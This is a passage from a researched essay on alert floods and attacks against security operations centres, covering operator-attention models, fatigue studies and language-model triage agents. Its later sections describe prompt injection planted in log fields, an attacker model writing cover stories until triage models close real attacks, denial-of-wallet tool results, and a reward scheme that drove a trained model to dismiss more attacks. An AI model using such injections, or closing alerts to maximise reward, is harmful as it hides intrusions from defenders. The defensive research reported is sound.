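The last column divides the chance by m because the operator inspects only one in every m alerts. The result peaks at m = 3. Out of 300 alerts, an operator who tries to inspect them all judges about 41 correctly, while one who inspects every third alert judges about 68 correctly.

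The formula depends only on the product of the alert rate and the inspection time. Doubling the time it takes to judge each feint therefore helps an attacker as much as doubling the alert rate, and a defender can offset a doubled alert rate by halving the inspection time.

If the attacker doubles the rate to two alerts a minute, an operator who turns to every alert drops from about eight correct judgements an hour to about two. With highlighting, the best choice is now every sixth alert, and the operator makes about 16 correct judgements an hour, slightly more than the 14 before. But highlighting only protects the operator's concentration and doesn't give them more time, so with twice as many alerts, the chance that they correctly judge any particular one falls from 22.6% to 13.1%.

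The model's doubtful assumption is that new alerts interrupt work on earlier ones. This may be realistic for a control room with audible alarms, but a SOC analyst usually works from a list and can finish one alert before opening the next. If one alert arrives each minute and each judgement takes two minutes, that analyst would judge half of all alerts correctly, more than twice as many as the best highlighting rule achieves. For a SOC, the model mainly supports turning off pop-up notifications.

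### The case for ignoring alerts

Huang and Zhu ran simulations in which 60% of the attacks were feints, and an operator with enough time recognised every feint and 90% of the real attacks. Among the alerts that the operator inspected, the share without a correct judgement always fell as the operator ignored more of the other alerts, approaching 4%. This measure isn't much use on its own, since an operator who carefully inspected one alert a week would score very well.

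Their measure of risk is better because it penalises uninspected alerts as well as wrong judgements, and rewards correct ones. If the penalty for an uninspected alert is about as large as the reward for a correct judgement, the total risk falls until m is around 4 and then rises. Huang and Zhu conclude that some deliberate inattention minimises the risk. If the penalty is much larger than the reward, the risk only rises as m increases, and the operator should look briefly at as many alerts as possible, a policy they call "spray and pray".

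Whether defenders should ignore alerts depends on how much harm ignoring one does, and they rarely know this. An average from past cases can mislead them during a flood. The more feints there are, the lower the average harm from ignoring an alert, so defenders who rely on that average will ignore more alerts just when someone may be trying to hide an attack.

The defender also has to keep secret which alerts the operator skips. If the operator inspects every third alert and an attacker works out which ones, the attacker can use feints for those and time the real attack to fall in between. The chance that the operator judges the real attack correctly then drops from 22.6% to zero. Huang and Zhu did not test this, because feints and real attacks arrive in random order in their simulations.

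A defender could remove the pattern by choosing alerts at random. In the worked example with βτ = 2, the best random rule is to toss a coin for each alert, which gives a correct judgement on 18.4% of them. Giving up about four percentage points seems worthwhile to deny the attacker a known blind spot.

### Learning how much to ignore

In their follow-up paper, *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) replaced the fixed count with software that learns how many alerts to play down. In their example, an attacker keeps entering wrong passwords for a database while slowly changing a reactor's temperature. The login alerts keep the operators busy, so they respond too late to the temperature sensor alerts.

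The simulated operator in this version is more realistic. The operator's stress rises with every alert that arrives during an inspection. Huang and Zhu apply the Yerkes–Dodson law, a 1908 psychological finding that people work well under moderate stress and worse under more, so a minute of inspection under overload counts as less than a full minute. The operator may switch to an alert that looks more urgent, and is reminded to move on when an alert is too old for a response to help.

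RADAMS uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and increasingly chooses those with better results. Whenever the operator opens an alert, the program categorises it by whether it concerns physical equipment or computer systems and whether its criticality is low or high. It then plays down the next zero, one, two or three alerts. When the operator moves on, the program uses the outcome to update its estimate of the long-run penalty for playing down that many alerts in that category.

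In the main simulation, attacks arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average, and a real attack took an average of 15 to 20 seconds to inspect. Each unfinished or uninspected alert cost $300. Recognising a real attack earned $500 if it targeted physical equipment and $100 if it targeted computer systems. The best policy was always to play down the next three alerts, whatever the category. This reduced the estimated risk by 20% in one of the four categories, from $1,527 to $1,221, and by about 16% in the others. Three was the most the program could choose, so a higher limit might have reduced the risk further.

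Easily distracted operators benefited most from RADAMS. It reduced the risk by around $200 for operators who lost efficiency at the first interruption, and by about $50 for those who could take two interruptions without losing efficiency.

RADAMS did badly against cheap feints. Huang and Zhu gave the attacker a budget of $270 a day and set the price of a real attack at four cents. When a feint cost a tenth of that and feints made up more than 80% of the attacks, RADAMS was no better than leaving the operator alone. At 80%, the budget buys an alert every 3.6 seconds or so. Playing down three alerts then gives the operator about 14 seconds, which is too short for an average real attack. (When a feint cost half as much as a real attack, the most damaging mix was roughly half of each.)

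This is a serious limitation, because an alert flood consists of feints that are easy to produce. RADAMS looks more useful for an ordinary busy shift than for a deliberate flood. Even that is uncertain, because both of Huang and Zhu's papers rely on simulated operators.

### Using up the reserve

A SOC that falls behind can ask its analysts to work longer or call in extra ones. Researchers working with the US Army Research Laboratory built a program that decides when to do this. In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) attacked the program before any deployment because it was a candidate for use in SOCs run by American defence agencies.

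A simulated SOC received 1,919 alerts an hour and could inspect 1,920, figures based on past data from a real one. Its only other capacity was a reserve of 28,800 extra inspections to last two weeks. At the start of each hour, the program set the number of extra inspections to use, up to 2,400, based on the backlog and the remaining reserve. It had to allocate them in batches of 60, because an analyst who came in had to stay for at least 15 minutes.

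Shah and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning too. The attacker had a fixed budget of extra alerts and could see both the backlog and the reserve, which is more than most real attackers would know. A wait of up to two hours counted as green, two to four hours as yellow or orange, and more than four hours as red, meaning unacceptable.

| Attacker | Result over 500 simulated runs |
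|---|---|
| Same budget as the reserve, with a daily limit | Backlog always green |
| Same budget, no daily limit | Green in 97% of hours, never worse than yellow |
| 10% larger budget, with a daily limit | Red in 22% of hours |
| Alerts in batches of 30, with a daily limit | Red in 12% of hours |
| Alerts in batches of 30, after the defence was retrained | Green in 95% of hours |

The program worked well as long as the attacker could send no more extra alerts than the reserve could absorb. An attacker who could send 10% more than that, or 31,680 alerts in total over two weeks, exhausted the reserve, and the backlog then stayed high. The SOC would have received about 645,000 alerts in that time anyway, so an increase of about 5% was enough to make the wait unacceptable in more than a fifth of all hours. In a SOC with spare capacity for one alert an hour, any backlog that the reserve doesn't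 clear is practically permanent.

The attack with batches of 30 exploited the program designers' assumption that extra alerts would arrive in multiples of 60, like the defender's extra inspections. When Shah and colleagues let the attacker send extra alerts in multiples of 30, each batch could use up 60 inspections in the worst case. At that rate, 14,400 alerts would empty the reserve. The simulated attacker ran the reserve down this way and then used its remaining alerts to build up the backlog.

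Shah and colleagues fixed this by retraining the program on examples of the attack. The retrained version let the backlog grow somewhat larger before requesting help, and it also withstood batches of other sizes below 30, down to single alerts.

Two simple rules tested for comparison showed the same thing. Both waited until the backlog passed a set level. The first then cleared only the excess, while the second brought the backlog down to its normal size. Against small batches, the first rule was quite robust, but the second ran out of reserves. Bringing the backlog back to normal lets an attacker decide when the defender spends its reserve.

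People can overreact in a similar way. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Cyber Resilience Against Deceptive Information Attacks* (2024) discusses Huang and Zhu's kind of attack in road transport. In its example, attackers trick traffic operators into believing that signals have failed across a wide area, and the operators start emergency procedures without considering how unlikely such a failure is.

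*Two Can Play That Game* measured only delay. In its simulation, every alert took the same time to inspect, and analysts never misjudged one under pressure. Huang and Zhu modelled errors caused by haste but left out the reserve staff. A real flood would probably cause delay and errors at once, since analysts who see the reserve running out have good reason to hurry.

### What load does to people

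Psychologists have studied alarms for decades, mostly outside computer security. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) uses this work to argue that a heavy stream of alerts harms judgement in more than one way. Attention narrows, so an analyst misses a genuine alert at the edge of the screen. After repeated false alarms, analysts also conclude that the display is noise and stop paying attention to it. The paper points out that this conclusion is rational given their experience, but disastrous when a real attack arrives.

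Few experiments have studied security alerts in particular. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, explain that security professionals are hard to recruit because their work is sensitive, that public attack data tends to consist of raw traffic and logs, and that teaching volunteers to use real monitoring tools would take too long. They therefore built a simple web application and wrote 73 alerts for it, based on real ones at their university. Each alert reports "impossible travel", meaning one account has logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins.

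*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) used this application to compare two groups, with 51 participants in the analysis. The researchers recruited them at the university, mainly through computing mailing lists and security courses. Each participant decided which of 50 alerts to refer to a senior analyst. False alarms made up 25 of the alerts (50%) in one group and 43 (86%) in the other.

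| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of true alarms referred | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of referrals that were true alarms | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Time for all 50 alerts (minutes) | 13.4 | 18.8 |

Most of the fall from 0.80 to 0.33 probably reflects the smaller share of true alarms rather than worse judgement. Someone who refers 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would, given 25 of each, refer 20 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 80% of the referrals would be correct. Given 7 true alarms and 43 false ones, the same person would refer an average of 5.6 true alarms and 8.6 false ones, and only 39% of the referrals would be correct. The participants' overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at about 75%. Whatever the cause, the senior analysts who receive the referrals still have extra work.

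The two groups didn't differ significantly in the share of true alarms they caught, but this is only mildly reassuring. The group with more false alarms caught a smaller share on average (0.69 against 0.78), and each person in that group saw only seven true alarms, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The more informative difference is that people who saw more false alarms took about 40% longer per alert, averaging 21.4 seconds instead of 15.6. They could take longer because there was no time limit. Analysts in an alert flood would have more alerts to judge and might need longer for each one, which would raise both factors in Huang and Zhu's product βτ.

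The same paper's review of earlier alarm studies suggests that operators who lack the information to check an alarm tend to either obey all alarms or ignore all of them. Those studies withheld information rather than time, but an analyst with no time to look up the evidence is in much the same position.

A flood also makes real attacks a smaller share of what analysts see, which can affect detection even without time pressure. *Hacking The Human* had participants handle 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and found that accuracy fell as attacks became rarer. The false-alarm experiment found no clear loss of detection when 14% of alerts were real, and its researchers point out that the email study found its effect only at 1%. The two results are compatible if detection suffers only when attacks are very rare. In a working SOC, attacks often make up much less than 1% of alerts,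 even without added feints.

The speed at which events arrive has its own effect on performance. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2014) studied how people watching for threats are affected by the rate of events and the share that matter. In an article with the same main title, Sawyer reports that performance fell as events came faster and as real signals became rarer, and that people found the work mentally demanding. Sawyer also suggests that an attacker could use these effects to "hack the human rather than the machine". The findings support the basic assumption behind Huang and Zhu's model, but they don't show that accuracy follows its formula.

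None of these studies tested working SOC analysts under a deliberate alert flood. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment with high alert volume, involving 25 students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethical approval. The method in *SAIBERSOC* (2020) could help. It injects artificial attacks into a SOC's monitoring and measures how accurately analysts report them, so researchers can compare a set-up that produces many irrelevant alerts with one that produces fewer.

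Experiments with practising analysts have tested factors other than workload. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) had ten Tier 1 analysts at a commercial SOC judge 80 alerts each. Those who followed a set four-stage process were 2.5 times more likely to reach an accurate assessment than those who worked in their own way. The sample was small and came from one SOC, but the result suggests that analysts can improve without more time, which could help a team during an alert flood.

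Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the largest study of professionals, comes closer to measuring fatigue. The researchers randomly assigned 148 security professionals to investigate simulated alerts with or without an AI tool made by Dropzone AI, which commissioned the study. Among those without the tool, reports became 27% less detailed from one scenario to the next, and the quality of their conclusions fell by 20%, according to IT Brief UK. The researchers attributed both declines to fatigue and information overload.

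That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because there were only two scenarios and the alert in one may have given people less to write about. Two investigations are also much less work than a full shift, let alone an alert flood. The group with the AI tool finished 45% to 61% faster, was 22% to 29% more accurate, and kept its reports more consistent.

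## When a language model does the triage

A triage agent is a language model with tools that triages alerts in place of a human analyst, or before one sees them. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a typical one, the agent in Google's security platform, which searches the organisation's logs for evidence about an alert, refines its searches, and gives a verdict with an explanation. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports Google's claim that the agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and does in 60 seconds work that typically takes an analyst 30 minutes.

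Agents can triage alerts much faster than analysts can. An agent that spends 60 seconds on each alert gets through as many alerts as the fifteen analysts in the earlier example. Three copies could keep up with a flood of 150 alerts an hour, and they wouldn't get tired. But agents have their own limits, and they make mistakes that an attacker can encourage. Agents also refer some alerts to people, so a flood may still reach the analysts.

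### What an agent can run out of

A model's context length limits how much text it can take in at once. An organisation's logs are far larger than that, so the agent has to work from summaries or search results. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* (2026) describes a Norwegian test of four models on one attack scenario. Given an alert and a summary of the network logs, the models recognised none of the attacks. When they could choose from a set of prepared searches, they caught 93% on average. The best of them, GPT-5-mini, caught every attack but labelled every harmless case uncertain, which in a working SOC would send every false alarm to an analyst.

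Quotas can also limit the searches. Google Cloud's *Service limits* lists quotas for programs that query its security platform through one of its interfaces, including one event search a second and one raw-log search a minute, though customers can ask for more. An agent that made four searches per alert would reach its quota at 900 alerts an hour if they were all event searches, or at 15 alerts an hour if they were all raw-log searches.

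More thorough agents are also slower. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divided triage among several cooperating agents. Compared with a single agent using the same tools, this cut the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%, but raised the median time per alert from 45 seconds to 152 seconds and the text processed from 4,152 tokens to 23,600. (These tokens are the word fragments by which providers measure and charge for text, and are unrelated to token buckets.) *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) puts the typical time available for an alert at one to five minutes, and reports that reasoning in a few short points cut token use by 68%.

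Running more copies makes up for slow agents, but each copy costs money, and organisations cap their spending. Microsoft sells Security Copilot capacity in units. Once an organisation has used up its units and any permitted overage, analysts get an error message instead of an answer, according to Microsoft's *Manage security compute unit usage in Security Copilot*. Resolve AI, whose agent investigates operational faults rather than attacks, allows 250 automatic triages an hour and 750 a day by default. A flood that used the full hourly allowance would exhaust the daily one in three hours. Any further alerts would wait for a person or get the default action.

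### Short lists with attacks missing

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested two Gemini models in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Detection software first combined weak signals into alerts, and a model then decided which alerts analysts should see. The software detected 39 attacks in the scored part of a two-day run. The models cut the false alarms reaching analysts from about 33 a day to 3, but Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite did so for 17. Analysts would have seen a short, mostly accurate list of alerts, with no trace of those attacks.

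Training can make this worse. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst, and 0 for sending a false alarm to one. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to an analyst. Closing therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4.

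Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had never seen. In six training runs, the figure rose to between 43% and 86%. Canale suggests that the reward caused the increase but couldn't test this directly. If the explanation is right, an alert flood would make the problem worse, because feints lower the probability that any given alert is real.

### Why agents dismissed real attacks

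In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how agents go wrong. They built ALERT-BENCH, a test in which an agent receives one alert and must search a working SIEM for evidence before closing or referring it. The logs came from a four-day staged attack on a simulated company network. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 belonged to the attack.

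Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all using the model GPT-4.1. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. More computation didn't help:

| Method | Attack alerts missed | Tokens per alert |
|---|---:|---:|
| A single pass with up to three searches | 40.4% | 5,075 |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 54.2% | 28,002 |
| Investigation followed by checking questions | 70.2% | 33,438 |

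One cause was that agents treated an empty search as a sign that the activity was harmless. An agent might search for other activity from an address, find nothing, and close the alert, although it may have searched the wrong hours or the wrong field. An agent that chose each search based on the last one closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five methods, about a third of the missed attacks followed investigations that found no records.

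This could matter more during a flood. Google Cloud, for example, limits bursts of incoming data. If a flood delayed the logs of a real attack, an agent searching for them would find nothing. Tsegai and colleagues did not test this.

Asking an agent to review its own work also made its decisions less accurate. One method changed 95 decisions on review, 79 that had been right and 16 that had been wrong. The method with checking questions corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong. In most of the first method's reversals, the agent reinterpreted information it already had without retrieving any more.

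The agents also made about as many searches before closing an alert as before referring it to an analyst. They should search more before closing one, because an analyst may catch a mistaken referral but will probably never see a closed alert.

### How AIDA changed the process

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to correct these faults. It divides an investigation among three roles played by a language model and a fourth played by an ordinary program:

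- The Strategist decides what to search for and must commit to a proposed verdict, citing its evidence.
- The Executor, the ordinary program, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
- The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps.
- The Judge makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches. It may close an alert only if the evidence supports a harmless explanation or the search has been thorough enough.

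In one case, the Strategist proposed with 95% confidence that seven successful logins to one mail account in three minutes were an attack. The Adversary's rebuttal was that there had been no failed logins and no outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and referred 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.109 per alert. In a second scenario with fewer attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

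The debate between the roles probably explains less of this improvement than the design suggests. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same as the full system, using less than a fifth of the tokens. The other roles mainly reduced false referrals. Much of the gain in detection may therefore come from the Strategist's instructions to try other searches when one comes back empty and not to assume an alert is harmless because nothing was found. An organisation worried about floods might reasonably prefer to run the Strategist alone, since it uses fewer tokens.

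### What a flood would do to AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues did not test a deliberate flood, but their figures allow a rough estimate. One copy of AIDA could clear about 283 alerts an hour at a cost of $31 an hour, so it could keep up with a flood of 150 an hour. The flood that Tedesco and Aickelin replayed produced 300,299 alerts from 80 seconds of traffic. Clearing those would take one copy 44 days and cost about $33,000. A sensible team would group such similar alerts before passing them to an agent, despite the risk of hiding a real one.

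The larger problem is that AIDA's 18.4% referral rate is high only because 18% of the alerts in the sample were attacks. AIDA referred only 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, a SOC with 1,000 mostly harmless alerts a day, the volume *From Hype to ROI* assumes for a large enterprise, would get about 12 unnecessary referrals a day.

However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from someone scanning a website for weaknesses, and AIDA correctly referred 217 of those. An attacker can scan a public website as often as they like. If they produced 100 such alerts an hour as feints, about 99 would reach the analysts, because AIDA is meant to refer them. A good triage agent can remove harmless activity that happens to look suspicious, but attackers design feints to look suspicious. In this kind of flood, the agent would mostly move the bottleneck from the first analyst to the second.

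AIDA's few misses included all three alerts for another kind of scan and one of the two alerts for the intruder gaining administrator rights. These numbers are too small to show whether AIDA recognises the later, more dangerous steps of an attack as well as the earlier ones.

### Making an agent spend too much

An attacker may also be able to make an agent spend too much on a single task. When an agent calls its model again, the new request usually includes the results of earlier searches, and the provider charges for that text each time. Suppose the first request contains 2,000 tokens and each result adds 1,000. After N calls, the model has processed this many tokens of input:

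2,000 × N + 1,000 × N(N − 1)/2

Five calls come to 20,000 tokens and forty calls to 860,000, so eight times as many calls process 43 times as much text.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, tested "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which exploit this growth. A malicious tool returns bulky but plausible results and encourages the agent to call again. In the most extreme of 243 runs, the total input was 14,293 times that of the first call. Money is a better measure of the damage. The worst attack session cost $3.40, about 136 times as much as the most expensive normal session ($0.025). In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), similar attacks in an emulator raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times while the agent still completed its task correctly, so checking only the answers would not reveal the attack.

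The attacker may not need to supply false information. In one experiment in *OverServe* (2026), an agent had to start a job and confirm that it had finished, which normally took 5 tool calls. When background updates kept arriving, truthful reports from a status tool led the agent to keep checking, and it made 40 calls before reaching its limit. A triage agent that waits for suspicious activity to stop might do the same if an attacker keeps the activity going.

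Runaway spending also happens by accident. An accounting agent stuck in a loop made more than 15,000 calls in less than an hour and ran up a bill of about $50,000, according to a Mandiant case study in Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

### Budgets for agents

The obvious defence is a budget that the agent cannot change. In the software that runs the agent, Zhang and colleagues capped the size of each request, how fast requests grow, the number of tool calls and total spending. Together, these limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed. The growth limit usually triggered first, and it wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 harmless tests.

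A fixed spending cap interfered more with legitimate work. With a cap of $0.10, an agent finished 13 of 24 long tasks. When the software released a little more money after checking that the agent had completed a stage, the agent finished 22, and the average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113. Summarising old results worked better than deleting them. On tasks that needed earlier information, agents with summaries succeeded 10 or 11 times out of 12, depending on the provider, while agents with deleted histories succeeded twice.

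*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that gives each stage of a task its own budget and keeps a separate reserve, which cannot be refilled, for interrupted stages. The agent normally used about 179,000 tokens per task. Oversized tool results raised this to 913,000 for an unprotected agent but only 219,000 for a protected one, with little loss of success. Another kind of attack inserted bulky text into tool results. At its heaviest, affecting up to four results per task, the protected agent completed 43% of its tasks and the unprotected one 57%. But without the reserve, the protected agent's success rate under the three kinds of attack fell from 55–64% to 21–31%.

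None of these experiments involved security alerts. Chen and colleagues used customer-service tasks such as airline bookings, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls a tool. An outsider attacking a SOC usually controls only some of the text in its logs. They can create many log entries, but a search tool that returns 50 short records at a time would weaken the attack. The multiples of 136 and 658 are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do to a triage agent.

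The growth formula applies to any agent that keeps resending old results. So does the main weakness of a fixed spending cap, which is that an attacker can use it to stop the work. Releasing money as work progresses will be harder in a SOC. Software can check whether an airline has changed a booking, but it can't look up whether an alert is harmless, because that is what the agent is trying to find out.

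### When the evidence contains instructions

Logs often contain text that attackers wrote. A visitor to a website chooses the address they request and the name their browser gives, and anyone who tries to log in chooses the username. An analyst reads this text as evidence, but a language model receives it in the same stream as its instructions and may follow any instructions it contains. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to break in to do this, because the defender's own system logs the text and passes it to the model.

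Help Net Security reports that the criminal group TeamPCP, whose attacks Mandiant responded to in March 2026, used prompt injection against security scanners based on language models. Triage agents have a similar weakness.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how well this works on logs. For each test, they generated 120 malicious and 80 harmless artificial log entries and added text to one field of every malicious entry. GPT-4o-mini then had to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. The three tasks, four styles of injected text and four levels of defence made 48 combinations.

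Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification. False claims of authority were much more effective, and made an undefended model label 68% of the malicious entries harmless. Summarising was the most vulnerable task, and text that imitated the layout of a log and its conclusion succeeded 96% of the time against an undefended model. The manipulated summaries usually left the attack out or played it down and rarely called it harmless, so a check that looked only for a "harmless" label would have missed nearly all of them.

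| Defence | Success of the strongest attack on summaries | Average success, all attacks and tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 96% | 26.6% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted data | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marking, plus filtering suspicious phrases | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marking, plus a fixed set of permitted answers | 38% | 11.8% |

Every defence helped, but none was enough. Restricting the model to fixed answers worked best on average. Filtering did better against the strongest attack on summaries, though the difference is small for a sample of 120 entries. Injected text can still influence which of the fixed answers the model picks. Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, older model without tools, so their percentages may not apply to current agents. An agent that can also make repairs poses a greater risk, because false telemetry could lead it to make a harmful one.

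### Cover stories

Canale's experiments with newer models suggest that attackers don't need to plant instructions in the logs. A second model played the attacker. It wrote text for the fields an attacker would control, was told only whether the triage model closed the alert, and tried again. The texts that worked were cover stories that gave plausible, innocent explanations for the activity. Telling a model to treat log fields as data doesn't help here, because a cover story is data, and the model's mistake is to accept it without good reason.

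Flash-lite dismissed 19 of 46 attacks before the attacker added any text. It dismissed 22% of the rest after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 was much harder to fool. It dismissed 4 of 28 attacks without any added text and 17% of the rest after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that share. Few real attackers would see the verdicts so directly, but some could infer them from whether anyone responded.

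An attacker who finds a cover story that fools a language model may be able to reuse it, whereas fifteen analysts are less likely to all be fooled by the same one. When Canale repeated one triage run, the model gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, although Gemini 4 was not always so consistent.

Canale's best results came from limiting the model's influence. Fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it was highly confident. In three simulated runs, the detection software found 127 attacks. Only 25 of them depended on the model's verdict, and Gemini 4 missed none of those. It still cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In three further runs it missed four attacks, so the perfect score was partly luck.

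Canale also tried cover stories for seven of the attacks that depended on the model. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but analysts would still have learned of all seven attacks, because each had raised another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach.

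## Making thresholds and default rules fire

A cover story has no effect on a rule that only counts failed logins. That is a good reason to keep fixed rules alongside language models, but anyone who can generate enough failed logins can choose when that rule acts. If its response cuts off people or systems that the defence should protect, the result is a self-inflicted denial of service.

### Locking other people's accounts

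Account lockout is the simplest example. After a set number of wrong passwords, the system refuses every login to the account for a while, even with the correct password. This makes guessing impractical, but it also lets anyone who knows the username, which is often the owner's email address, lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords.

Liu, Squires and colleagues, in *Account Lockouts*, quote limits recommended by NIST, which sets standards for US government systems, the SANS training institute, the payment-card industry and Microsoft. They differ widely:

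| Recommendation | Failed attempts allowed | Length of lockout |
|---|---:|---:|
| NIST | Up to 100 | 30 seconds to 60 minutes |
| SANS | 5 | 30 minutes |
| Payment-card industry | 6 | 30 minutes |
| Microsoft, for Windows Server | 10 | 15 minutes |
| Microsoft, for its cloud login service | 10 | 1 minute |

Under the SANS recommendation, an attacker can keep an account locked all day by entering ten wrong passwords an hour. Locking out 5,000 employees this way would take about 14 login attempts a second, which is very little traffic.

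Liu and colleagues tested the attack on a multinational company of about that size, which agreed to the test and created an account for it. Using only public information, they found the company's webmail login page and sent it about 200 wrong passwords a minute. This used 13 kilobytes a second and locked the test account out of the company's systems while the attack lasted. On a second service, ten wrong passwords entered by hand were enough. The company could have blocked the single address the researchers used, but it had no defence against the same attempts sent from many machines.

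They also surveyed 2,066 organisations and found a vulnerable login page at about 58% of the universities and 77% of the companies. These figures measure exposure, not how often the attack happens. MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists the attack's likelihood as high.

Single sign-on, which lets people use one account for many services, makes a lockout more harmful. Liu and colleagues cite one login provider that served 42,232 other sites. Asking for a second proof of identity doesn't help, because the wrong passwords still count towards the limit.

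### Blocking the wrong address

A defence can instead block the address an attack seems to come from. But the sender of a packet fills in its source address, and can use someone else's.

The Tor relay owner who received a complaint about forged probes in 2024 was one of many. The complaints began on 20 October, according to the Tor Project's account of the attack, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024). Someone was sending packets that appeared to come from Tor relays and from the servers that keep the list of relays. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024) explains that the attacker aimed these packets at decoy machines and at networks whose intrusion detection systems lead to complaints, some of them automatic. The complaints went to the relays' hosting companies, some of which blocked or suspended the relays.

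OCCRP's *Unknown hackers crashed the darknet during the US election* reports that the attack temporarily shut down 50 to 150 of Tor's thousands of machines. Investigators found the source, and it went offline on 7 November. The Tor Project said the attack had no effect on users, although OCCRP reports that some lost access. Nobody has established who carried it out or why.

Osservatorio Nessuno describes the packets as login attempts, but packets with a forged source address could hardly have got that far. They were requests to open a connection, and the replies went to the relay, so the attacker couldn't complete the handshake or try a password. Systems that required a completed handshake before sending a complaint would have had no reason to send one. Snort's developers added much the same check in response to Stick.

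Forged addresses have misled administrators for years. In January 2009, attackers sent queries to DNS servers, which translate website names into addresses. They forged a victim's address as the sender so that the servers' large replies would overload the victim's connection. Many people suggested blocking the apparent sender. *Root query DNS amplification / DDoS attack* (2009), a notice from the DNS software maker Simple DNS Plus, warned that this was "exactly what the attacker wants you to do", because it would block the victim.

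An attacker gains more from each forged packet if the block it triggers lasts. In *Your Censor is My Censor*, Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues studied national censorship systems. Many of these systems detect forbidden content and then block traffic between the two computers involved for some time. An attacker can send forged packets with forbidden content to make the censor block traffic between two innocent computers. The attacker doesn't need to be on the route between them, as Bock and colleagues explain in a summary.

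### Filters made from an attacker's traffic

People wrote the rules in these examples, but some defences generate their own. In the early 2000s researchers built systems that produced signatures automatically, because a new worm could spread faster than anyone could analyse it. Such a system collects suspicious traffic, finds byte sequences that the samples share, and passes them to a filter that blocks any traffic containing them.

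Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could make these systems block legitimate traffic. If the attacker sends fake worm traffic containing part of a web address that customers request every day, the system may produce a signature that blocks those customers. Chung and Mok called this an "allergy attack". As in an allergy, a protective system reacts to something harmless and does the damage itself.

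Chung and Mok (2007) argue in *Advanced Allergy Attacks* that testing each new signature on a sample of normal traffic, and discarding it if it matches too much, is not a sufficient safeguard. They designed two attacks that get past this test and analysed them using two signature generators, Polygraph and Hamsa. Depending on the case, the resulting signatures would have blocked between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon or Google.

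A sample could fall short because it can't include pages the website has yet to publish, and it may include few visits to pages that people seldom open. Polygraph and Hamsa were research systems, so the percentages may not apply to commercial filters. But the same danger exists wherever a defence learns what to block from traffic that strangers can send.

### Isolating machines and deleting files

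An intruder who has reached a shared server could exploit the automatic quarantine that Marcus Hutchins recommends. The intruder would deliberately trigger an alert for stolen credentials there, and the defence would disconnect the server from all its users.

An attacker may be able to trigger endpoint software without breaking in. The security company SafeBreach found that text submitted through a website could make Microsoft Defender delete the site's entire database. Antivirus programs look for byte patterns from known malware, and such a pattern can be harmless on its own. If a visitor submits text containing one and the website saves it in its database, the antivirus program may treat the whole database file as malware.

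In slides for the security conference Black Hat (2024), the researchers say they remotely deleted four different databases. They also made the program delete a browser's history when the user visited a malicious page. Microsoft released a fix, but the researchers told the company it was incomplete. Microsoft rated the problem as a moderate denial of service and left the other routes open. That seems a low rating for the loss of a production database, though a recent backup would limit the damage.

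### When a response costs more than it saves

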